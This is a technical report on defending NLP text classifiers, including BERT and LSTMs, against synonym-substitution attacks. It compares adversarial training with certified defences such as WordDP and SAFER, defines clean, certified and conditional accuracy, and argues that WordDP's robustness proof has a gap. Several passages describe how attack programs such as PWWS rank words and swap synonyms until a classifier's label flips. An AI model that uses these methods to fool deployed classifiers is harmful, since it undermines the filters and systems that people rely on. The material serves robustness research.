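# Combining adversarial training with certified defences to improve clean accuracy in NLP models

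## Word substitution attacks and the two kinds of accuracy

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most are neural networks, and even those that label ordinary text well will often change their label when someone swaps a few words for synonyms. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have two main defences against this. Adversarial training trains the network on altered texts so that it learns to label them correctly. A certified defence proves that no swap from an agreed list can change the label of a given text.

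Training a model to be provably robust usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered text. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found that a normally trained network classified 89% of unaltered film reviews correctly, while the same kind of network trained for provable robustness classified 81% correctly. They called it an open problem to achieve state-of-the-art accuracy and provable robustness together. One proposal is to combine certified defences with adversarial training, in the hope that adversarial training recovers the lost accuracy. Whether it can depends a good deal on whether accuracy is measured on unaltered text or on text altered by an attack.

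### How synonyms fool a classifier

One review in IMDB, a standard benchmark of 50,000 film reviews, contains the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". Jia and colleagues' normally trained network correctly labelled this review negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

The network turns each word into a list of numbers, called a word vector, and uses these vectors to compute a score for every label. "Found" and "discovered" have similar but not identical vectors, so swapping one for the other shifts the scores slightly. The label can change if the margin (the gap between the top label's score and the runner-up's) is small, or if several swaps shift the scores in the same direction. A typical attack program ranks the words of a text by their influence on the score, then replaces them one after another until the label changes.

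*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) reports that a word substitution attack on BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, cut its accuracy on IMDB from 91% to 20.1%. Newer and larger models are also vulnerable. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) cites recent work in which large language models used to classify text fail on altered inputs.

The effect of a word substitution attack depends on which words count as synonyms. Ye and colleagues accept any word whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original's. Jia and colleagues take up to eight nearest neighbours, then use a language model to remove swaps that make the sentence implausible. Giving all synonyms the same vector would make swaps harmless, but it would also erase distinctions that a classifier of film reviews needs. If *a* resembles *b* and *b* resembles *c*, all three must share a vector, and Jia and colleagues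 found that this puts 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

There are too many variants to test them all. If a sentence has *n* words and each has *m* independent options, counting the original, there are $m^n$ possible sentences. Ten words with three options each give 59,049. For IMDB reviews, Jia and colleagues counted a median of $10^{31}$ variants per review and a maximum of $10^{271}$. A review with 103 replaceable words and one synonym for each would reach the median. An attacker needs only one variant that works, but checking every variant of a median review would take about 300 trillion years at a billion variants a second.

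Many defences therefore limit the number of swaps. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, introduced WordDP, a certified defence that averages a classifier's outputs over randomly reworded copies of the input. In their definition, the attacker picks at most *L* words of the sentence and replaces each with one of its listed synonyms. Write $S_L(x)$ for the set of all sentences the attacker can reach from *x*, including *x* itself. With *m* options per word, its size is

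$$|S_L(x)| = \sum_{k=0}^{L} \binom{n}{k}(m-1)^k,$$

where *k* is the number of words that change, the binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose them, and each has *m* − 1 replacements. For a 100-word review with five options per word, a limit of *L* = 5 leaves about 78 billion sentences. That is tiny next to the $5^{100}$ (roughly $10^{70}$) without a limit, and still too many to run through a neural network for every review. Setting *L* = *n* gives back $m^n$, and this hardest case is the one Ye and colleagues mostly study.

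The attack model excludes inserted or deleted words, paraphrases, and synonyms missing from the list. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, object that most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, when a real attacker can use any word. A certificate of this kind is always relative to a particular list and a particular *L*.

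### Adversarial training and certification

Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, sort the defences into three families: adversarial training, methods that detect or control the alterations, and certification. The usual formula for adversarial training comes from image classification, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum. Carried over to word swaps, it reads

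$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{x' \in S_L(x)} \ell(\theta, x', y)\right].$$

Here *θ* stands for the network's adjustable weights, *y* for the correct label, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data, and the loss *ℓ* is a number that grows as the network's score for the correct label falls. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the reachable sentence with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that sentence. If someone could solve the inner problem exactly, a small enough loss would itself be a guarantee of robustness, as Mądry and colleagues point out. Nobody can do this for text, because a search covers only a small part of $S_L(x)$ and may miss the worst sentence. Jia and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison because a search at every training step would have been prohibitively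 slow. Faster attacks have appeared since, but Bouri and colleagues still describe the method as much slower than standard training and without formal guarantees.

Certification replaces the search with a proof that, for a classifier *f* and an input *x*, $f(x') = f(x)$ for every $x'$ in $S_L(x)$. A certificate computes a lower bound on the margin across the whole set without checking each sentence individually. If the bound is above zero, no allowed rewording can change the label. Finding the exact minimum margin is computationally intractable for networks of ordinary size, according to *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), so practical methods compute a looser bound that is easier to find. A failed certificate can therefore mean either that some rewording changes the label or that the bound was too loose. Some certificates are deterministic, such as those from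 interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. Others, including WordDP's, rely on random samples and hold with a probability that the user sets in advance.

### The accuracy measures, on one invented test set

Suppose a classifier with a certificate for some fixed *L* labels 100 film reviews, and one attack program makes at most *L* word swaps per review. The program skips reviews the classifier already gets wrong. Each review falls into one of five groups (the numbers are made up).

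| Group | Label on the unaltered review | Certified? | Label after the attack | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | yes | right | 60 |
| B | right | no | right | 14 |
| C | right | no | wrong | 16 |
| D | wrong | yes | wrong | 3 |
| E | wrong | no | wrong | 7 |

The reviews in Group D are both certified and misclassified, which is possible because the certificate proves only that an attack cannot change the predicted label. No group contains certified reviews whose label changes under attack, since the certificate rules that out.

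**Clean accuracy** is the share of unaltered reviews that the classifier labels correctly. Groups A, B and C count, which makes 90%.

The **certified ratio** is the share of reviews with a certificate, whether the label is right or wrong. Here it is A plus D, or 63%.

**Certified accuracy** is the share of unaltered reviews that have both a correct label and a certificate. Only group A meets both conditions, so certified accuracy here is 60%. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use the same measure for images, and Wang and colleagues use it for text. Ye and colleagues call a review "certified" only if its label is also correct. Their figures therefore exclude group D, and any comparison with a certified ratio from another paper has to account for that.

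**Empirical robust accuracy** is the share of reviews that the classifier still labels correctly under a particular attack. Under this attack, it still labels groups A and B correctly, which gives 74%. A different attack could give a different number.

Wang and colleagues use **conventional accuracy** to mean the share of inputs that a model labels correctly. They say the inputs can be clean or adversarial, and they plot the two separately. The invented classifier has a conventional accuracy of 90% on clean reviews and 74% on attacked ones, so the term means little unless one specifies the type of input.

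(The WordDP paper has one more measure, conditional accuracy: among the reviews with a certificate, the share whose attacked version gets the correct label. Here it is 60 out of 63, or 95%, and group D is the whole reason it falls short of 100%.)

The reviews with a correct label split into those with a certificate and those without, and it follows that

certified accuracy = clean accuracy − share of reviews that are correct but uncertified.

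In the example, the certified accuracy of 60% is the clean accuracy of 90% minus the 14% and 16% of reviews that were classified correctly but not certified. Similarly, one smoothed classifier of Ye and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 88.09% on IMDB and a certified accuracy of 81.16%, so it classified 6.93% of the reviews correctly without a certificate. Certified accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, but raising clean accuracy does not by itself raise certified accuracy. If better training turned all seven reviews in group E into correct but uncertified ones, clean accuracy would rise to 97% and certified accuracy would stay at 60%.

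The list omits the measure a defender would most like to know, which is the share of reviews that the classifier labels correctly on *every* sentence in $S_L(x)$. This true robust accuracy is infeasible to compute for the same reason that exhaustive testing is infeasible. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on it and empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound, so in the example it lies between 60% and 74%. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes the same bounds for image classifiers. The uncertainty comes entirely from the 14 reviews in group B. A stronger attack might cause the classifier to mislabel some of them, and others might be robust but uncertified because the proof is too loose.

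A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, and the gap between the two depends heavily on training. The best IMDB model that Jia and colleagues trained for certification had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an accuracy of 75.0% under attack, so its robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. The same architecture, trained instead on randomly reworded reviews, had a certified accuracy of 0.3% and an accuracy of 35.2% under attack. The second model is therefore much less robust than the first, but its exact robust accuracy remains uncertain.

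### Where the question comes from

Wenjie Wang, lead author on the WordDP paper, included that work as a chapter in a 2022 doctoral dissertation at Emory University, *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples*. The dissertation ends with a short list of future work, where Wang first discusses how hard it is to build WordDP's randomness into the training of a large pre-trained model such as BERT. Wang then proposes, in part of a single sentence, to "adopt adversarial training to improve overall conventional accuracy", but gives no training recipe or experiment.

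Conventional accuracy can refer to accuracy on clean or attacked inputs, so the proposal has two readings. The first is that adversarial training should recover accuracy lost on ordinary text, such as the drop from 89% to 81% in Jia and colleagues' network. The second is that it should help the classifier label attacked text correctly, including text for which no certificate exists.

The dissertation gives some support to each reading. In its review of earlier defences, Wang writes that adversarial training can also act as a regulariser (something that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely) and improve precision, which fits the first reading. The word "overall" perhaps fits it too. But the WordDP chapter uses conventional accuracy mainly to test how well the method withstands adversarial examples, and it reports that WordDP's conventional accuracy on clean text is close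 to 100%. If that figure is right, there was hardly any clean accuracy left to recover, so attacked text is the more likely target. The figure is strange, though, because the undefended model, a small recurrent network (an LSTM), has a clean accuracy of only 88.4% on IMDB and 91.8% on AG News, a set of news stories in four categories, and random rewording does not normally make a classifier more accurate on the original text. So the second reading seems more probable from the dissertation's text, while the first is the more pressing problem for certified defences in general.

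The first reading concerns the 10 reviews in groups D and E of the invented test set, which the classifier gets wrong even without an attack, and the second concerns the 16 in group C. If adversarial training corrected all 16, accuracy under this attack would rise from 74% to 90%, but certified accuracy would stay at 60% unless the certificate also came to cover some of them.

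## How WordDP certifies a prediction, and how accurate it is

WordDP bases its guarantee on differential privacy, a theory developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A differentially private computation includes enough randomness that changing one record hardly changes the results. Wang and colleagues treat a sentence as the database and each word as a record, so swapping a word should hardly change the classifier's output.

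### Differential privacy

Call a randomised computation *A*, and let *D* and *D′* be two databases that differ in one record. The computation is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *O* of possible results,

$$P[A(D)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(D')\in O].$$

A small ε means strong privacy. At ε = 0, every result has the same probability whichever database is used. At ε = ln 2, about 0.69, no result can be more than twice as likely with one database as with the other. According to NIST, the American standards agency, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy.

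When the output is a number, adding random noise to it is enough. A choice from a list needs a different tool, the exponential mechanism, which picks an item at random but favours items with high scores. Ted, in *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism*, explains it with a poll for the best science-fiction book. The leading book has 50 votes, two others have 49, and another has 47. With ε = ln 2, one extra voter may at most double a book's chance of winning. A book one vote behind therefore gets half the leader's chance, and a book three votes behind gets an eighth. In its general form, the mechanism picks item *r* with probability proportional to

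$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,u(D,r)}{2\Delta}\right),$$

where *u* is the item's score (its "utility") and Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that any item's score can change when one record changes. The poll can do without the 2 because an extra voter never lowers a score.

The guarantee holds only if the list of items is the same for both databases. If a book could be chosen under *D* but was missing from the list under *D′*, its probability under *D′* would be zero, which would break the guarantee for any finite ε. WordDP's proof depends on this requirement.

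Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, were the first to turn differential privacy into a defence for classifiers. Their method, PixelDP, treats an image as the database and its pixels as records, and adds noise to the image or to one of the network's layers. Suppose the resulting computation is ε-differentially private and gives each class a score between 0 and 1. Write $g_i(x)$ for the average score of class *i* over the noise. Then a small attack that turns *x* into *x′* can change this average by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ in either direction:

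$$g_i(x)\le e^{\varepsilon}g_i(x')\quad\text{and}\quad g_i(x')\le e^{\varepsilon}g_i(x).$$

The proof uses the fact that the average of a score equals the integral, over all thresholds *t*, of the probability that the score exceeds *t*. Differential privacy limits the change in each of those probabilities to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so it limits the change in the integral to the same factor.

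A certificate follows. In the worst case, the attack divides the top class's average by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and multiplies the runner-up's by $e^{\varepsilon}$. The top class *c* stays on top if it started with a large enough lead:

$$g_c(x)\;>\;e^{2\varepsilon}\max_{i\neq c}g_i(x).$$

This covers a change of one record. If an attacker can change *L* records, the standard argument applies the one-record bound *L* times, which turns ε into *L*ε and makes the required lead much larger.

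### From a sentence to a certificate

A slightly noisy pixel is still a pixel, but there is no word a tenth of the way from "terrible" to "awful". Wang and colleagues therefore use the exponential mechanism, and the items it picks from are whole sentences, namely the set $S_L(x)$ of all rewordings of *x* with at most *L* swaps. Let *p*(*z*) be the list of class scores that the base model gives to a sentence *z*, with the scores summing to one. The utility of *z* is

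$$u_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-\lVert p(z)-p(x)\rVert_1\big),$$

where the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes in all the class scores. A rewording that leaves the scores alone has a utility of 1, and one that changes them a lot has a lower utility. Wang and colleagues take the distance to lie between 0 and 1. Utility then lies between $e^{-1}$ (about 0.37) and 1, and the sensitivity is Δ = 1 − $e^{-1}$, about 0.63.

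To follow the mechanism exactly, one would have to run the base model on every sentence in $S_L(x)$, which means 78 billion runs for the 100-word review with five options per word and *L* = 5. WordDP takes a shortcut. It draws *n* sentences from $S_L(x)$ with equal probability, runs the base model on each, and corrects for the equal probabilities by giving each sentence the weight that the exponential mechanism would have given it:

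$$w_x(z)=\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,u_x(z)}{2\Delta}\right),\qquad g_i(x)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_x(z_k)\,p_i(z_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_x(z_k)}.$$

This takes *n* + 1 runs of the base model, one for *x* itself and one for each sampled sentence. (Wang and colleagues leave out the denominator. Including it makes the scores sum to one and does not change which class comes first.)

In this invented example, the base model gives the original review a score of 0.90 for "negative" and gives four sampled rewordings the scores in the table. With two classes, a change in one score changes the other by the same amount, so the distance is twice the change in the "negative" score.

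| Rewording | Score for "negative" | Distance | Utility | Weight at ε = 0.5 | Weight at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.905 | 1.43 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.905 | 1.43 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.670 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.368 | 1.16 | 1.34 |

The plain average is 0.725. The weighted average is 0.742 at ε = 0.5 and 0.758 at ε = 1, so a larger ε moves the average closer to the original review's score. But a larger ε also increases the ratio between the two class scores required for certification. At ε = 0.5 the ratio is 2.88, just above the required $e^{1}$ = 2.72, so WordDP certifies the prediction. At ε = 1 the ratio is 3.14, below the required $e^{2}$ = 7.39, so WordDP does not certify it.

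Four samples are far too few, of course. To allow for sampling error, Wang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of *n* independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its true mean. For *C* classes and confidence η, every class's average lies within

$$h=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2C}{1-\eta}}$$

of the truth with probability at least η. WordDP subtracts *h* from the top score, adds it to the others, and issues a certificate only if the top score still exceeds $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times the runner-up. (Strictly, the inequality is for plain averages. At ε = 1 a weight can reach 2.2, so the weighted scores can exceed 1 and a careful implementation would need a somewhat wider interval.)

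With two classes the runner-up's score is one minus the top score, and the condition becomes a single threshold:

$$g_c(x)>\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{1+e^{2\varepsilon}}+h.$$

For 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, *h* is 0.047. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), a later defence that averages over texts with randomly deleted words, uses the same number of samples and confidence level for each prediction.

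| ε | Score needed, no sampling error | Score needed, 1,000 samples at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.778 |
| 1.0 | 0.881 | 0.928 |
| 1.5 | 0.953 | 0.999 |

The required score passes 1 just above ε = 1.5, so WordDP cannot certify any review beyond that point. Using 4,000 samples raises this limit only to about 1.87. In a task with four classes, the runner-up's score can be much lower. At ε = 1, ignoring sampling error, a top score of 0.72 is enough if the other three classes share the rest equally.

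This limit on ε also keeps the weights close together. If distances stay between 0 and 1, the largest weight is at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$ times the smallest, or 1.65 times at ε = 1. WordDP is therefore close to a plain average over random rewordings whenever it can certify a prediction. Huang and colleagues accordingly class it with SAFER as randomised smoothing, the family of certification methods that average a base model's outputs over random alterations.

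### A gap in the proof

The threshold $e^{2\varepsilon}$ does not contain *L*, so it is the same for 40 swaps as for one. The standard argument would multiply ε by 40. Wang and colleagues avoid this by defining any two sentences in $S_L(x)$ as neighbours, however many words they differ in. The check below of whether the proof supports this is original to this report.

WordDP generates its candidate sentences by rewording the input it receives, so an attacker who changes *x* into *x′* also changes the set of candidates from $S_L(x)$ to $S_L(x')$. However, the proof by Wang and colleagues uses one set, with one size and one total weight, for both sentences. As in the book poll, the list must be the same for both databases, and this requirement can fail whenever *L* is smaller than the number of replaceable words.

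A sentence of two words is enough to show it. The first word can be *a* or *a′*, the second *b* or *b′*, and *L* = 1. Suppose the base model gives these scores to class A, with the rest going to class B:

| Sentence | Score for class A | One swap or fewer from *ab*? | One swap or fewer from *a′b*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ab* | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| *a′b* | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| *ab′* | 0.9 | yes | no |
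| *a′b′* | 0.1 | no | yes |

The plain average around *ab* is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.633, so the smoothed classifier predicts A. Around *a′b* it is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.367, so the prediction is B. WordDP would certify *ab* even though this one allowed swap changes the label. At ε = 0.1, WordDP's weights move the two averages only slightly, to 0.629 and 0.371. The ratio of class A to class B around *ab* is therefore 1.70, above the required $e^{0.2}$ = 1.22. The condition still holds after allowing for sampling error with 1,000 samples, since 0.629 − 0.047 = 0.582 exceeds 1.22 × (0.371 + 0.047) = 0.51. Without sampling error, the false certificate appears at every ε up to about 0.25.

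With a shared set the problem goes away. If *L* = 2, all four sentences are candidates whichever of them is the input. The average around *ab* is then 0.5, as it is around *a′b*, and WordDP rightly refuses a certificate. The general proof is short. Let *R* be the shared set and let $G_i(x)=\sum_{z\in R}w_x(z)p_i(z)$ be the total weighted score of class *i*. Replacing *x* with *x′* changes the utility of each *z* by at most Δ, so each weight changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. If the condition $G_c(x)>e^{2\varepsilon}G_i(x)$ holds, then

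$$G_c(x')\ge e^{-\varepsilon/2}G_c(x)>e^{3\varepsilon/2}G_i(x)\ge e^{\varepsilon}G_i(x'),$$

and class *c* stays on top, with a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ to spare.

That spare factor also compensates for an error in the sensitivity. The distance between two lists of class scores can be as large as 2, not 1, because going from (1, 0) to (0, 1) changes each score by 1. The utility can therefore fall to $e^{-2}$, and the mechanism, as Wang and colleagues define it, is not ε-differentially private. With the correct range, each weight can change by a factor of $e^{0.684\varepsilon}$ instead of $e^{0.5\varepsilon}$. Two such factors multiply to $e^{1.37\varepsilon}$, which is below $e^{2\varepsilon}$, so the certificate still holds given a shared set. The error doesn't affect the two-word example either, because the distances in its two averages are at most 0.8.

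With a shared set *R*, a plain average over *R* is the same for every sentence in it, so a smoothed classifier without weights would be robust by construction, apart from sampling error. Only the weights make the prediction depend on the input sentence, which is why the condition on ε is needed.

Two inputs share a set only if *L* is at least the number of replaceable words and the synonym lists are closed, meaning that all the synonyms of a word have the same list. Wang and colleagues assume closed lists, but real lists are rarely closed, and when Jia and colleagues tried closing them, "good" and "terrible" ended up in one group. Wang and colleagues tested *L* values of 5, 10, 20 and 40. AG News stories average 38 words and IMDB reviews 231, by Huang and colleagues' count, so *L* = 40 covers every word of a typical news story, while *L* = 5 falls well short on both datasets and leaves a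 large mismatch between the sets. In the 100-word review with five options per word and *L* = 5, a single swap by the attacker puts 94% of the original candidate sentences outside the attacked review's set. Those sentences already contain five swaps and keep the word that the attacker changed, so they are six swaps away from the attacked review.

For small *L*, the proof does not show that the two average scores are close, so the certified figures for those settings are not guarantees. This does not mean that WordDP's predictions are fragile in practice. The two-word example is deliberately extreme, and two sets of billions of similar sentences may well have nearly the same average score even if they hardly overlap.

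No correction seems to exist. The entry for Wang and colleagues' paper in the ACL Anthology, the conference's official archive, lists none, and Wang's dissertation repeats the theorem and its proof a year later. Goyal and colleagues restate the guarantee in their survey without objection. Errors of this type have turned up in related work. Habernal (2021) proved that ADePT, a system that rewrites text to protect its writer's privacy, is not differentially private, contrary to its developers' claim. The true sensitivity was at least six times higher than their figure.

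### Accuracy on clean and attacked text

Wang and colleagues tested WordDP on IMDB and AG News, with the small LSTM as its base model. They trained the LSTM on ordinary text for several epochs (passes through the data), then on one random sentence from $S_L(x)$ for each training text, to prepare it for the rewordings it receives at prediction time. This is not adversarial training, because the word swaps are random rather than chosen to raise the loss.

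The attack was PWWS, a program that takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and replaces named entities with similar ones. For each word, it picks the synonym that changes the model's score most. Without a defence, accuracy on the attacked texts was 17.2% on IMDB and 19.4% on AG News. The paper's main text describes no attack designed for WordDP's averaged classifier, and such an attack might reduce its accuracy more than PWWS does.

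Raising ε lowered certified accuracy, which approached zero on IMDB at about ε = 1.5, where the two-class threshold reaches 1 with 1,000 samples. A higher ε also increased conditional accuracy, the share of certified texts whose attacked version gets the correct label. Wang and colleagues attribute this increase to reduced randomness at high ε. Selection probably contributes too, because only the texts with the most lopsided scores are still certified at high ε.

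The effect of *L* is harder to explain. On AG News, a larger *L* usually gave higher certified accuracy. This couldn't happen with a fixed classifier, because a text that is safe against 40 swaps is also safe against five. But WordDP's classifier changes with *L*, and Wang and colleagues argue that the extra randomness makes inputs harder to tell apart and so easier to certify. Later, with the attack fixed at up to 40 swaps, they report that a larger *L* lowered certified accuracy, which they attribute to the condition being harder to meet. The condition is the same for every *L*, so both effects must come from how *L* changes the averages. Larger values of *L* helped more on attacked text than on clean text.

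With *L* fixed at 40, WordDP's accuracy rose when the attacker could make more swaps. The WordDP paper attributes this to the PWWS attack, which makes many swaps only on texts that are hard to attack, and those texts are easier to defend.

The paper's headline comparison is this one:

| Defence | Accuracy on IMDB | Accuracy on AG News |
|---|---|---|
| WordDP | 0.972 | 0.719 |
| SAFER | 0.727 | 0.647 |
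| DNE | 0.823 | 0.909 |
| IBP | 0.722 | 0.823 |
| None | 0.172 | 0.194 |

IBP is Jia and colleagues' model trained with interval bounds. DNE (Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble) trains on artificial sentences in which each word's vector is a random mixture of the vectors for that word and its synonyms. Wang and colleagues describe both as defences without a certificate, although Jia and colleagues reported a certified accuracy for IBP.

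WordDP's 0.972 can't be compared directly with the much lower figures for IBP and DNE, because it measures something different. The IBP and DNE figures are conventional accuracy on attacked text, which counts every attacked text. WordDP's figure is conditional accuracy, which leaves out every text that failed to get a certificate, and those are the texts most likely to be misclassified. On the invented test set of 100 reviews, the same classifier has a conditional accuracy of 95% and an accuracy under attack of 74%. The 0.972 is also the highest figure WordDP reached over all its settings. Since conditional accuracy rises with ε while the number of certificates falls, the best setting may be one with few certified reviews. If WordDP had certified 20% of the reviews there, 0.972 would mean about 19 correct reviews in every 100, and the 80 uncertified reviews would not be counted.

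Even with this advantage, WordDP scored below IBP and DNE on AG News. Its conventional accuracy there was lower still, as Wang and colleagues found it generally was.

The 0.719 also seems too low. If the certificates are valid, a certified text can be wrong after the attack only if it was wrong before, and Wang and colleagues report clean accuracy close to 100% on AG News. Suppose clean accuracy was only 91.8%, like the undefended model's, and only 40% of the stories had certificates, roughly the lowest value on the dissertation's plot. Even if every misclassified story was certified, conditional accuracy would be 1 − 0.082/0.4, or 79.5%. The best measured value, 0.719, is lower than that, so the attack apparently changed the labels of some certified stories.

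The gap in the proof could explain this, as could a mismatch between synonym lists. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, whereas Wang and colleagues suggest building the certified lists from GloVe word vectors, and a certificate does not cover swaps outside its list. SAFER has a different proof and scored even lower on AG News, which supports the mismatch explanation if its figures in the same table are also conditional accuracies. The paper does not make clear whether they are.

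WordDP's speed advantage over SAFER is easier to accept. WordDP took 6.25 seconds to certify and classify one text on IMDB and 3.21 seconds on AG News, while SAFER took 230.35 and 96.68 seconds, so WordDP was about 37 and 30 times faster. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to SAFER having to compute the overlaps between synonym lists, which WordDP does not do.

### Why clean accuracy is not close to 100%

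Whether adversarial training could recover lost clean accuracy depends mostly on how much WordDP loses. Wang and colleagues report no loss, with accuracy close to 100% for WordDP and 88.4% for the undefended LSTM on IMDB. If both figures referred to the whole test set, averaging over random rewordings would have corrected nearly all of the network's mistakes.

Results with a far stronger model make that very hard to believe. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a large pre-trained language model, and measured a clean accuracy of 93.47% on IMDB and 94.84% on AG News without any defence. With random deletions and averaging, accuracy fell to 88.26% and 93.33%. A single-layer LSTM would have to have beaten undefended RoBERTa by several points while using a type of defence that lowered RoBERTa's accuracy.

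The two figures almost certainly have different denominators. Attack programs usually skip texts that the model already misclassifies. If Wang and colleagues measured WordDP only on the remaining texts, a score close to 100% is unsurprising. For example, if the LSTM classifies 884 of 1,000 reviews correctly and WordDP gets 870 of those right, WordDP's accuracy is 98.4% on the filtered set, but only 87.0% on all 1,000 reviews if it gets the other 116 wrong. Wang and colleagues do not mention such a filter in the main text, so this is an inference. WordDP's clean accuracy on the full test sets is therefore unknown, and so is the amount of accuracy that adversarial training would have to recover.

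Certified accuracy has the same problem. Wang and colleagues treat it as nearly equal to the certified ratio, reasoning that almost every clean prediction is correct. If they measured it on a filtered set, their figure overstates certified accuracy on the full test set, since 80% of 884 reviews is only 71% of 1,000.

### BERT, and a version without certificates

In the dissertation, Wang also applied WordDP to BERT, this time without training on reworded text. Wang considers it unrealistic to add a noise layer to a large pre-trained model and use WordDP throughout its training. The results appear only as plots, for *L* between 1 and 40 and for ε up to 1.5 on IMDB and 2.5 on AG News. According to Wang, they follow the same trends as the LSTM results, with certified accuracy falling as ε rises and accuracy on attacked text much higher than without a defence. Wang also lists as a shared trend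 that conditional accuracy can fall as ε rises, but this is the opposite of the LSTM result. Wang adds that other certified defences such as SAFER reach a certified accuracy of nearly zero in this setting.

The obstacle to training may be smaller than Wang suggests. WordDP randomly chooses words before the text enters the network, so it needs no noise layer, and anyone fine-tuning BERT for a task can use reworded sentences. Huang and colleagues did the equivalent with RoBERTa, training it on texts with randomly deleted words, and say that this improves performance. The BERT runs therefore tested WordDP with a base model that had not been trained on the noise, so they are a poor guide to what WordDP could achieve with a pre-trained model.

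The dissertation also describes a version of WordDP that gives up the certificate in order to label more attacked texts correctly. It reverses the sign in the utility,

$$u_x(z)=\exp\!\big(\alpha\lVert p(z)-p(x)\rVert_1\big),$$

so that the rewordings whose scores differ most from the input's now get the largest weights. (The factor α scales the distance. Wang gives the sensitivity as *e* − 1, which corresponds to α = 1.) The idea is that an attacked text is an exception among its neighbours. If most rewordings of it get the correct label, the ones that disagree with it most are probably right.

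Wang sets ε to 10. A certificate at that value would require the top score to be $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times the runner-up, which rules out certification. The advantage of such a large ε is that it makes the weights very unequal. Suppose an attack has pushed a negative review's score for "negative" down to 0.40, and two of its rewordings score 0.45 and 0.90. The second rewording gets about 109 times the weight of the first, so it almost entirely determines the label, which is correct.

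The same arithmetic can cause errors on clean text. If an unaltered negative review scores 0.90 and two of its rewordings score 0.85 and 0.40, the rewording at 0.40 gets 109 times the weight of the one at 0.85, and the review may get the wrong label. The method cannot detect whether its input has been attacked. Wang acknowledges a trade-off between accuracy on clean and attacked text and says that ε = 10 was meant to raise accuracy on clean examples, but the chapter gives no separate results for this version.

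## Why clean and certified accuracy pull apart

WordDP's published figures don't show how much clean accuracy it loses. The loss is clearer for SAFER, because Ye and colleagues measured clean and certified accuracy on the same reviews while varying how freely the defence rewords them.

### How SAFER certifies a review

To classify a review, SAFER makes thousands of random rewordings of it, runs the base model on each, and predicts the most common label. The score $g_c(X)$ is the share of rewordings of review *X* that get label *c*.

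The attacker can replace each word *x* with any synonym in the list $S_x$. SAFER draws its random replacements uniformly from a separate set $P_x$. To build $P_x$, Ye and colleagues collect every word connected to *x* by a chain of synonyms, then keep the *K* most similar to *x*, or all of them if there are fewer than *K*. So *K* controls how much SAFER rewords a review but doesn't affect what the attacker may do.

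If the attacker replaces *x* with *x′*, SAFER draws from $P_{x'}$ instead of $P_x$. The damage depends on how far the two sets overlap. The smallest overlap among the attacker's options for one word, and the resulting figure for the whole review, are

$$q_x=\min_{x'\in S_x}\frac{|P_x\cap P_{x'}|}{|P_x|},\qquad q_X=1-\prod_{j=1}^{R}q_{x_{i_j}}.$$

*R* is the number of words the attacker may change, and the product runs over the *R* words with the smallest overlaps. (Despite the similar symbols, a large $q_x$ is good for the defender and a large $q_X$ is bad.)

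At least a fraction $1-q_X$ of the random rewordings are common to the original and the attacked review, and their votes stay the same. In the worst case, all the other rewordings voted for the top label before the attack, and the ones that take their place vote for the runner-up. The top label's share can therefore fall by at most $q_X$ and the runner-up's can rise by at most $q_X$, so the prediction is safe if the margin exceeds twice that amount:

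$$g_y(X)-\max_{c\neq y}g_c(X)>2q_X.$$

With two classes, 5,000 rewordings and 99% confidence, sampling error adds about 0.046 to the required margin. $q_X$ measures the mismatch between candidate sets that breaks WordDP's proof.

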